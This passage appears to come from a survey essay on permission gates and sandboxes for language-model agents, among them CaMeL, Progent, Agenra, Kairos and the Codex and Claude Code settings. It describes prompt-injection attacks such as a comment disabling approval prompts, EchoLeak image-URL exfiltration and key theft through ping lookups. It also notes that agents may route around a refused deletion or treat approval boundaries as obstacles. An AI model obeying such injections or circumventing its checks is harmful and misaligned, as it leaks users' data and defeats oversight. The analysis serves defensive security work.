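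A gate that examines an agent's tool calls is much like the network, and it will approve a correctly formed deletion even when its purpose is wrong. Hardy's compiler was allowed to overwrite the billing records in the same way.

### What the objection leaves standing

In the file transfer, both ends want the copy to be correct. Saltzer and colleagues reason differently about cases where an end may misbehave. Two programs that want to keep their messages private should encrypt the messages themselves, because otherwise the data is exposed inside each computer and the network has to handle the keys. But a designer may also want the network to encrypt everything automatically, in case "a misbehaving user or application program" deliberately sends out information. Saltzer and colleagues say the two kinds of encryption do different jobs and neither can completely do the other's.

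Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, treats trust as the deciding question, asking who is responsible for a function and whether that party can rely on others to perform it. Military organizations, for example, want to use commercial computers without having to prove that the computers will keep secrets, so they often encrypt the links between the machines to avoid depending on the endpoints for security. Moors applies the same reasoning to network congestion. Programs on the Internet are supposed to send less when the network is busy, but network operators have no reason to trust them to do so.

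The end-to-end argument also depends on identifying the right endpoint. Saltzer and colleagues point out that in a telephone conversation the ends are the two people, who can ask each other to repeat something. On that view, the endpoint of an agent's task is the person who asked for it. Adams knows whether he wanted a file deleted, while the model has only text that Baker may have helped to write. So the argument supports asking Adams about a doubtful deletion at least as strongly as it supports relying on the model's judgment.

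Checks inside the agent can still stop some attacks that an outside monitor can't. In Leong's 42 trials with a valid record and a permitted directory, the model's resistance was the only safeguard against the deletion. With the higher output limit, 6 of the 42 trials ended without a deletion, so resistance prevented at most 6. A better model would have prevented more. The monitor limits how much damage an attacker can cause through the agent, and the model's resistance affects how often the attacker causes it.

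An inside check becomes dangerous when an owner uses it as a reason to weaken the outside one. Suppose Adams gives his agent both the target list and an unrestricted network connection because it has passed every injection test. Nothing outside the model now prevents it from sending the list to Baker. By Anderson's rule, the whole model has become part of the security apparatus, and Adams would have to verify it.

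## Permission gates and sandboxes around language-model agents

Adams can avoid verifying the whole model by putting a check between the agent and the things it acts on. Developers do this with gates and sandboxes. A gate is software that examines each action the agent proposes and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach, whatever the gate has allowed. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the settings as what the agent can touch and when it must ask for permission.

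### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent that summarizes Adams's email also has to send the summary to his colleague Clark, and the model obeys Baker's hidden instruction to send Baker the target list.

1. The model proposes a call. It writes the name of a tool, send_email, and the arguments: Baker's address, a subject and an attachment. So far this is only text, and no message has gone out.
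2. The gate parses the text. It checks that the tool exists and that each argument has the right form, and it works out what the arguments refer to, such as which file the attachment's path leads to once the gate has followed any links.
3. The gate looks up the rules for send_email. Adams's policy allows messages to Clark, asks Adams about anyone else in the department, and denies the rest.
4. The gate decides. Baker is outside the department, so it denies the call. If the message had been for someone else in the department, the gate would have paused and shown Adams the recipient and the attachment.
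5. When the gate allows a call, it carries it out with the arguments it checked. It signs in to the mail server with a password that never appears in the text the model receives, so the model can't reveal the password or use it to send mail by another route.
6. The gate returns the result to the model. After a refusal this is an error message, and the model can go on with the summary.

The Orange Book does not specify what to do when one rule permits an access and another forbids it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to a University of Vermont guide.

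When the gate requires a person's approval, it has to record exactly what the person approved. Suppose Adams approves a reply to Clark, but the gate records only that he approved one use of send_email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that an injected message can then use up the approval and send out private data, after which the gate refuses the reply Adams wanted to send. If the approval covers only the exact arguments Adams saw, the gate refuses the injected message because its arguments differ.

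### Why a shell command is hard to judge

A permission gate can easily check the recipient of an email, which is a separate argument with an obvious meaning. Coding agents can also run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a Unix computer, and these are harder to check because each command is itself a program. The gate can recognize a harmless command such as `ls`, but `python build.py` runs whatever the file build.py contains, and the agent may have just written that file. To judge the command, the gate would have to determine everything the program will do, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

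The shell also gives the agent a second way to reach files. Claude Code has built-in tools for reading and editing files, but according to the University of Vermont's guide, a control on those tools does not automatically cover the shell. Permission rules decide whether a shell command may start, but the programs it starts can then open files on their own, including any that hold passwords, which would undo the protection in step 5.

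A gate on tool calls can check every call and still miss some of the agent's effects. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) object that checks built into agent software cover only a declared set of tools, so complete mediation depends on an assumption about how someone set up the agent.

### A sandbox beneath the gate

An operating-system sandbox starts the command with limited rights and doesn't need to interpret it. The limits also apply to any program the command starts. If build.py tries to write outside the project folder, the operating system refuses the write, even if nobody predicted it. Janus protected users from ghostscript in the same way.

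OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both combine a permission gate with a sandbox. The defaults below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and from Anthropic's documentation as of July 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Where a sandboxed command may write | usually the current workspace | the working directory, a temporary directory and any the user adds |
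| Network | off | asks the first time a command needs a new domain |
| Fewer prompts | "on-request" asks only when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox | "auto-allow" runs sandboxed commands without asking |
| Who answers | the user, or a reviewing model | the user, or a classifier in "auto" mode |

Most commands can run inside the sandbox without review, so the permission gate needs to check only requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

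The user can weaken both layers. OpenAI describes one Codex setting that removes the limits on files and the network and another that turns off approval prompts; together they give Codex full access. By default, Claude Code does not treat an unavailable sandbox as a hard failure, which goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. According to Anthropic's documentation of May 2026, an organization that relies on sandboxing for security has to turn on a setting to change this. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that limits the company's own staff to two sandbox modes, one that is read-only and one that can write to the workspace.

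An agent must not be able to change the settings that control its permission checks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A comment in a source file instructed the agent to switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. The approval check was outside the model, but the agent could change the setting that controlled it, so the check was not tamper-proof in Anderson's sense.

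A sandbox also protects only what its configuration covers. In 2026 developers disclosed that agents had reached external systems from misconfigured test environments. Even a correct configuration limits only where data can go. Tallam and Miller (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) point out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

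### Separating the plan from the data

In Adams's case, the gate stopped the message to Baker, but Baker's text had still determined what the agent tried to do. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the agent so that untrusted text can't do this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL builds on a pattern by the programmer Simon Willison that splits the agent's work between two language models.

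Suppose Adams asks the agent to send the weather report to the address in Clark's latest email.

1. A privileged model receives Adams's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Clark's latest email, find an address in it, fetch the weather report, and send the report to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable. The privileged model never sees the text.
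3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns one value, and the interpreter stores it.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design that builds on CaMeL, the record lists where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others, so the extracted address is still marked as coming from Clark's email.
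5. Before it sends the report, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their records to a policy. Each policy is a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny."

Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities. Unlike Hardy's tickets, they are labels on data, closer to the compartments that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

Suppose Clark's email quotes a message from Baker that says to forward the target list. The program has no step that fetches the list, and the quarantined model has no tool to fetch it, so the instruction doesn't change what the agent does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

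Baker's text can still corrupt a value. The quarantined model might return Baker's address instead of Clark's, and the program would then send the report to Baker. If the report is secret, a policy can block the call because the report's record doesn't list Baker as a reader. If anyone may read the report, the call goes through unless a policy also requires the address to come from a trusted source.

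### CaMeL with and without the defense

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with 629 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. Hempel and colleagues ran it with three agent models, with and without CaMeL.

| Agent model | Attacks that succeeded: no defense | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, no attack: no defense | With CaMeL |
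|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

CaMeL's security result is consistent across models, but published estimates of its task performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an ordinary agent. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, while Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, report 77 percent. Hempel and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system and turned on CaMeL's security policies with nobody available to approve blocked actions, which probably lowered CaMeL's score.

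CaMeL also has to write its whole program before the agent reads anything. If Adams asks the agent to do whatever is on Clark's to-do list, the privileged model can't write the steps, because it never sees the list. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of such open-ended tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent whose user is honest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it does not carry over when several CaMeL agents give one another work, even if each agent is secure alone. They propose a protocol that keeps trusted instructions separate from untrusted data when one agent calls another. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new protocol.

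### Permissions that change during a task

An agent that learns its task as it goes needs permissions that can change, but an attacker may try to change them too. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a gate that uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them.

In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that the task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The policy-writing model therefore proposes rules that also permit reading 20 recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes a tighter rule that permits posts only to that name.

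The software has to tell the first kind of change from the second without trusting the model that proposed it. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows no call that P forbids. Any other change is an expansion. The rules consist of simple tests on the names and arguments of tools, so an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, can settle the question. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval. In the example, one of the 20 emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this email fools the policy-writing model into proposing a rule that permits it, the solver will report an expansion.

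Progent guarantees that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, so the value of the guarantee depends on who approves. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, but that result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, because the approval step blocked nothing. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Hempel and colleagues, who ran Progent with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the policy writer, found a smaller improvement, from 47.0 to 11.5 percent.

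Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

### Limits on how often

Some permissions should allow only a limited number of uses. Adams may want the agent to send a report once, but an agent that retries after an error could send it twice. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a gate that counts uses and proved properties of its core in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs.

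In one example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice. The policy requires that the body come from a tool that selects the approved fields, that the address come from a designated directory, and that there be at most one attempt. The agent refers to the text and address by name, and the gate looks up the stored values, so the agent can't submit the private report while claiming to use the public summary. The stored values never change, so the mail tool uses the same values the gate checked. The gate counts the attempt before it calls the mail tool, so a failed attempt still counts, because the message may have gone out before the error appeared.

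Counting makes policies harder to revise. Suppose a task may delete files A and B once each, and the gate searches its permissions in order:

| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | one deletion of B | one deletion of A | allowed | refused |
| Revised | one deletion of A or B | one deletion of A | refused | allowed |

Deleting A now uses up the first permission and leaves none for B, even though the revised policy looks more generous. A second deletion of A can use the second permission. Agenra includes a check that certifies a revision only if every sequence of calls that worked before will still work. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that kept existing work intact and none of the 30 that did not.

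The check does not establish that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on reports from one to two keeps every existing sequence working but also permits a second report. The rules can also fail to capture what the owner meant. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found that their report policy let the agent run an attacker's text through the field-selecting tool and send the result to Alice, so they had to add a rule to prevent it.

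### Holding an action until its purpose is clear

A permission gate sometimes has to decide immediately, without enough evidence to tell whether an action is safe. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent setting up a software project from a web guide. One step in the guide is to add a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Legitimate guides include such steps too. If the gate refuses, ordinary setups fail, and if it allows the script, it may let in an attack.

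Their monitor, Kairos, can defer the decision. It puts the script in a copy of the project that only the agent can see, and the agent keeps working there. When the agent saves its code, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, now has the evidence to discard the script, which was never in the real project folder.

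Kairos is a practical example of the edit automata that Ligatti and colleagues studied, and like them it can't delay every step. When a request would return only a report of success, Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in answer. If the agent needs the actual reply, the reviewer has to decide before the request goes out.

In Kairos, the monitor sits at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach it as operations on files or the network, so nobody has to predict what a script such as build.py will do. Kairos refuses any operation that a rule forbids. It releases any other operation if the values that direct it, such as a destination, come from a trusted source and the policy allows its data to go there. It defers everything else.

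With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the rate of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1 percent of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7 percent without it. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that passed tool calls to the monitor in place of file and network operations. The test therefore covers the policy and the reviewer, but only indirectly covers the boundary that distinguishes Kairos from other gates.

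### The three requirements

Each of these systems meets some of Anderson's requirements better than others.

| | Invoked on every access | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | every tool call in the program | untrusted text never reaches the planner | no proof of the interpreter; Python is hard to analyze |
| Progent | every call that passes through it; one way of installing it misses an agent's built-in tools | rules can't loosen without approval | the matching and comparison are fixed procedures, but a model writes the rules |
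| Agenra | every call to a declared tool | the agent can't change rules through its tools, but the boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code | Lean proofs of the core; the Python around it is outside them |
| Kairos | every file and network operation that leaves the virtual machine | outside the virtual machine | Hempel and colleagues assume it; nobody has proved it |

Kairos comes closest to complete mediation, but it exempts one connection, between the agent and the company that runs its model. The agent has to send everything it reads to that company, and Hempel and colleagues treat the connection as internal and assume the company doesn't work with the attacker. By Anderson's rule, the owner must then trust the company, as well as the host computer and the software that runs the virtual machine. It is hard to see how anyone could examine all of that completely.

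Agenra comes closest to verifiability, but its proofs do not cover the declarations of what each tool does. If a tool's description omits an effect, the check cannot detect that effect, as with Weld and Etzioni's planner.

An agent's written answer can carry data out without being checked. Dongol describes EchoLeak, an attack in which an email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data in the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image, which sent the data out. Progent and Kairos both exclude from their scope harm that an agent does through its text alone.

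### What counts as a secure agent

A proof needs an exact statement of what the gate should guarantee. Noninterference is too strict, because a useful assistant replies to meeting requests with its user's free times, even when an attacker sends the request. Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

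For a run τ, let Act(τ) be what the attacker supplies and Obs(τ) what the attacker sees. Two runs τ₁ and τ₂ form a leak if

Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) and Obs(τ₁) ≠ Obs(τ₂)

If the attacker does the same thing in two runs and sees different results, the results must reveal something about the user's data, which is a leak. The agent has relative security if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak with the same secrets. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the user's calendar, the definition permits it, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same message. If the instruction also makes the agent include a password-reset code, this violates the definition, because no email makes the reference agent send one.

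Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use before the agent reads anything untrusted. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes only one call and that the moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the user's data. It is written in Isabelle/HOL and covers an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. An agent that has to reply to an email after reading it can't work under this rule. Dongol also notes that a monitor that refuses everything passes the test, so task completion has to be measured separately.

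His second paper extends the comparison from leaks to actions. Relative integrity requires, roughly, that an attacker can make the agent do only what the reference agent could also do with the same trusted inputs. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email contains "also pay Mallory £1000" and the agent obeys, it violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Obeying "change the payee to Mallory" is allowed, because the reference agent would have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her. The owner has to fix that weakness in the plan, which is to pay whoever the invoice names. A stricter property, relative robustness, also requires the reference agent to reproduce a leak and its accompanying actions in the same runs.

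These definitions apply only to agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted text. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because there is no reference agent to compare them with. The theory therefore appears not to cover Codex and Claude Code, which choose each command after seeing the result of the last one.

### What the gates cost

The simplest gate refuses everything that its rules don't clearly permit. Hempel and colleagues tested a version of Kairos that did this. It stopped about as many attacks as the full system, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks, compared with 85.1 percent under the full system.

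Open-ended tasks are harder still. On the AgentDyn benchmark without attacks, an undefended agent completed 53.3 percent of tasks and Kairos completed 51.7 percent, while the benchmark's developers report 6.7 percent for Progent. Under attack, Kairos completed 37.1 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the undefended agent, mostly because later steps depended on actions that Kairos was still holding. Stronger models may reduce these losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable, and many of the other figures come from older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

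Gates also slow the agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to the number of stages in each task: writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) as an ordinary agent, according to figures that Hempel and colleagues cite. Kairos used 17.7 percent more tokens without attacks and 33.6 percent more with them. It added about two milliseconds to each file operation, far less than a model takes to respond.

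Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL needs a Python function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organization with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They have an interest in the problem because they sell security to such organizations, but it is an old one. Hardy's fourteen "ands" and "ors" came from a single operation, opening a file. Automatic rules avoid this work but depend on a model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent, calls hand-written policies error-prone and notes that the automatic updates rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver helps only if whoever approves an expansion recognizes a bad one.

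Rules about the origin of data also don't cover whether the data is correct. Arunkumar and colleagues study agents that schedule repairs for machines such as aircraft engines. A call that reports three cycles of remaining life for a healthy engine can pass every permission and origin check and still lead to an expensive mistake. Their monitor adds a rule from physics: an engine's remaining life never increases, and it decreases by at most one cycle per cycle of use. They had to write this rule specifically for engines.

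### Prompts that people accept by habit

A gate that asks a person about every doubtful action needs fewer of these rules, but the person eventually stops paying attention. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability relies on good habits, but people who see frequent prompts get into the habit of approving them.

According to *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a software vendor's guide, Anthropic's engineers found that developers approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The guide adds that they do so without careful review, but the percentage alone doesn't show this. Most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer might also approve 93 percent. Measuring carelessness would require inserting requests that should be refused and counting how many of them developers approve.

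Still, it makes sense to ask for approval less often. Tallam and Miller propose three levels: reading open data needs no prompt, changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and sending something outside the organization needs approval by more than one method. Progent's solver also reduces prompts. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code reduce prompts the most, since they let the gate approve ordinary commands without asking anyone.

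### When the gate is itself a model

Rules cannot settle every request, and asking a person about the rest can interrupt them too often. With OpenAI's Auto-review feature, a second model reviews requests to leave the sandbox instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a Codex agent that sees a compact transcript of the work and decides only whether one action should run. It is meant to refuse, for example, actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for passwords, or risk irreversible damage. It does not review actions that the sandbox already permits.

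OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent for a reason Anderson would have recognized. Developers optimize the main agent to finish the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome." The reviewer is not rewarded for finishing the task.

OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions where a person approves everything, and that the reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions it examines. Like the 93 percent for human approvers, this approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks an action, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through. OpenAI says the reviewer catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped and did well on the company's own tests of dangerous actions.

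Kairos provides more evidence about what a reviewing model contributes. When there was no attack, the rules alone released 83 percent of operations, and the reviewer wrongly refused only one of the rest. The reviewer's judgment raised the completion rate from 42.7 to 85.1 percent. Hempel and colleagues also varied the agent and reviewer models, scoring each pair by the share of tasks completed multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. With a medium-sized Qwen model as the agent, the score was 93.1 percent with a medium or large reviewer, 80.6 percent with a small one, and 40.7 percent with no defense.

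But nobody can verify a model the way a reference monitor should be verified. It may answer differently when the wording changes slightly, and it has to read the untrusted text to judge it, so an attacker can try to persuade it. On AutoDojo, a benchmark whose attacker rewrites its instructions after each failure, attacks on Kairos succeeded 8.8 percent of the time. They succeeded in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's. The reviewer may also make the same errors as the agent, especially if both are the same model, as they were in the main Kairos tests.

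A designer can limit the harm a reviewing model can do by giving it little authority. In Kairos, the reviewer can release only operations that the rules deferred, not ones they refused. Whatever it decides, everything leaving the virtual machine must still pass through the monitor. Auto-review has more authority because its approval can let an action run outside the sandbox, so the owner relies on a model for those actions. OpenAI turns on Auto-review for its own staff but also blocks network destinations it doesn't want Codex to reach.

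## Whether the same reasoning explains the move from planner to gate

Suppose Adams asks a language-model agent to bring disk use below 90 percent, the task Weld and Etzioni used for their softbot. As in their example, paper.tex exists only on the disk. This time, no planner checks the agent's steps for harm. The agent proposes "rm paper.tex," and a gate outside the agent decides whether the command runs.

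### The disk-cleaning task behind a gate

The outcome depends on the rule that somebody wrote for deletions.

| Gate's rule | paper.tex is only on the disk | paper.tex is also on tape |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every deletion | Adams loses the file | the agent frees the space safely |
| Refuse every deletion | Adams keeps the file | the agent can't free space that Adams could spare |
| Ask Adams | it depends on whether he remembers that he has no backup | he probably approves |
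| Allow a deletion only if the tape has a copy | the gate refuses | the agent frees the space safely |

The second rule protects the file even when the agent's records are wrong, because this gate doesn't use them. It also blocks a lot of harmless cleanup, as Rodney's "hands-off" label did.

Only the last rule matches the softbot's constraint, and it requires the gate to have its own information about the tape. Agenra, for example, has history rules, which can require a review between reading a file and sending it. A similar rule could require an archiving call before a deletion. It would have to tie both calls to the same file, or archiving notes.txt would permit deleting paper.tex. It would also miss any edit Adams made between the two calls, unless the gate compared the tape with the disk. Someone also has to think of the rule first. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that their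 monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy.

Weld and Etzioni's planner could make a backup, but none of these rules can, so the agent has to think of archiving on its own. A capable model may well do so, especially if the refusal is informative. Kairos, the monitor that can hold an action until its purpose is clear, notifies the agent which actions it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands. When Hempel and colleagues ran AgentDojo with attacks, the agent completed 69.5 percent of its tasks with Kairos and 59.8 percent without it, and they attribute part of the gain to these notices.

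A model may also try another way to do what the gate refused. It could overwrite paper.tex with an empty file, which frees the space without deleting the file, so a rule about deletions would allow it. The softbot's constraint would allow it too, because it protects only the statement that paper.tex is a file, which remains true when the file is empty.

### The two designs side by side

| | Harm test inside the planner | Gate outside the agent |
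|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | the goal, the plan so far, a written description of each command's effects, the softbot's own records | the proposed action, the policy, any records the gate keeps |
| When it acts | while the planner is choosing steps | when the agent requests an action |
| Response to a harmful step | archive first, find another step, or refuse | refuse, ask a person, or in some designs hold the action |
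| What it assumes | the descriptions and records are correct, nobody else changes the files, the planner is not hostile | every route to the files passes through the gate, the agent can't alter it, the policy covers the harm |
| How it fails | a false record or an omitted effect leads to a deletion that seems to satisfy every constraint | the policy permits the harm, the agent finds an unchecked route, or the gate blocks useful work |

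The planner fails when somebody omits an effect from a command's description, and a gate can fail in much the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, describes an attack on Claude Code that used "ping," a command that tests whether another computer responds. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it allowed ping without asking. Before ping contacts a computer, the machine has to look up the computer's name, and that lookup goes out over the network. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the name to be looked up. The paper attributes this to a mistake in the list of permitted commands. Somebody had treated ping as harmless, much as a softbot programmer might leave an effect out of a description.

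### What the softbot's builders wrote about protection

The softbot group's papers do not describe considering an outside check and rejecting it, which would have helped show that security reasoning drove the change. Weld and Etzioni compare their constraints only with other ways of changing how the agent itself chooses its actions. The closest they come to discussing the engineering of dangerous systems is asking how agent safety relates to software safety.

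Rodney had an obvious place for a gate because it sent every command through a single component, the executor, which passed it to the Unix shell and interpreted the output. Etzioni and colleagues describe the executor as relatively straightforward and mention no check in it.

File permissions appear in their work mainly as facts about the world. Rodney's description of the command that counts the words in a file requires the file to be readable, and marks this requirement as one the planner may satisfy by any means. If the file isn't readable, the planner can therefore look for a command that makes it so. Unix would still enforce the limits of the account Rodney ran under, but within those limits the planner handled a missing permission like any other unmet condition.

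Security comes up in passing. Etzioni and colleagues list intrusion detection among the jobs they hoped softbots would do, and they distinguish softbots from computer viruses. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) reject softbots that move between machines, partly because moving might expose the user's goals and preferences.

The group had contact with people who understood protection. *The softbot approach to OS interfaces* (Etzioni, Levy and colleagues, 1995) presented the softbot to software engineers, and Henry Levy was an operating systems researcher who had written a book on capability machines. The papers on planning and safety don't mention an outside check, but that doesn't show that nobody in Seattle thought about one. It does suggest that the group saw the danger as a planner's mistake rather than an attack, which was reasonable for their planner.

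### The reasons that builders of gates give

People who build gates usually start by distrusting the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a process, with no assumptions about its behavior, and counts it as a possible attacker of the gate. As evidence, the paper analyzes eleven attacks on real agents and the security principles each one violated. It also argues that making models robust isn't enough on its own, because attackers repeatedly got past defenses built into image classifiers and have since done the same with language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents minimal permissions to limit the damage from "compromised or misbehaving agents," a phrase that covers both an attacker's influence and the agent's own faults.

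Many of these builders cite the founding texts. *AgentKernel* (2026) traces its principles to the reference monitor and to Saltzer and Schroeder, and claims novelty only for applying them to agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls its design an application of unchanged principles. Other papers describe what they changed. A conventional monitor decides whether a subject may access an object, whereas the gate in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) decides whether a particular action proposed by a machine may receive a temporary authorization. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) keeps the monitor's structure but moves it from the operating system to the interfaces that control cloud services. The design tries to achieve complete mediation by having those services reject any change that doesn't carry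 the broker's credentials.

A related-work section can't show what led someone to a design, because people write these sections to place finished work among earlier work. Some of the claims in them are also generous. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) states that its lowest layer meets all three of Anderson's requirements, with verification in TLA+, a language for specifying and checking designs. But checking a design does not by itself establish that the running code follows it, which is why the seL4 team needed a separate proof for the C code.

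*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes every credible action-level defense as a reference monitor, but acknowledges that this is a retrospective reading, "a lens, not a discovery." It interprets one defense, RTBAS, as enforcing a classical rule about keeping untrusted data away from trusted operations, while noting that RTBAS doesn't invoke the rule by name. A later reader can fit the old vocabulary to a design whose builders didn't use it, so the fit is poor evidence that the old texts inspired the design.

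Ideas from security engineering also reached agent design by other routes. *Parallax* (2026) separates an agent's reasoning from the execution of its actions and credits the idea to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH's developers split it into a small part with high privileges and a larger part with few, so that an attacker who took over the larger part still couldn't perform the privileged operations. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) uses the example of Android phones, which confine each installed app to its own files. OpenSSH and Android belong to the same tradition as Anderson's report, but their developers could have built them without reading it.

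The order of events makes it less likely that agent developers deliberately applied Anderson's 1972 reasoning. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, using a checklist of 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks. They found a full equivalent for 11 and none for 65, and most of the missing ones were protections. Agents had gained the ability to run commands, load extensions and keep stored state within about three years, one product feature at a time. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to developers treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that a running program may be hostile. The designers of the operating systems Anderson criticized had also thought deliberate attack unrealistic. His reasoning therefore describes the agent developers' mistake well, but it can't have guided them when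 they made it.

### Why planners gave way

Language models replaced planners mainly because they could do more. The softbot's users filled in menus that software translated into logic, and the 1995 version still had no natural-language input. Its programmers had to write a logical model for each new Internet service. According to Etzioni and Weld, these models and other background information about the Internet made up about 30 percent of the softbot's code, while the planner made up 25 percent. A language model accepts an ordinary sentence and can use many commands that nobody has described for it. No failure of the harm test contributed to the change, because the test was still unimplemented when the group published it.

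The change also removed the lists of effects that the planner's test uses. A proposed command such as "python build.py" comes without one. A reference monitor can work without the list because it needs only the identity of the program, the object and the kind of access. Because a program might be malicious, Anderson wanted a check that ignored its purpose. The same check suits a builder who isn't worried about attackers but can't predict what a script will do. Most papers that cite Anderson present the gate as a defense against attackers or misbehaving models and seldom mention the loss of effect lists.

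Some gates have brought back effect lists, as Agenra does with its declarations of what each tool does. That works for a tool like send_email, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that such fine-grained rules don't suit agents that operate a browser, a phone or a whole computer. A click on a screen has no fixed meaning, so neither a harm test nor a detailed permission rule has much information to use.

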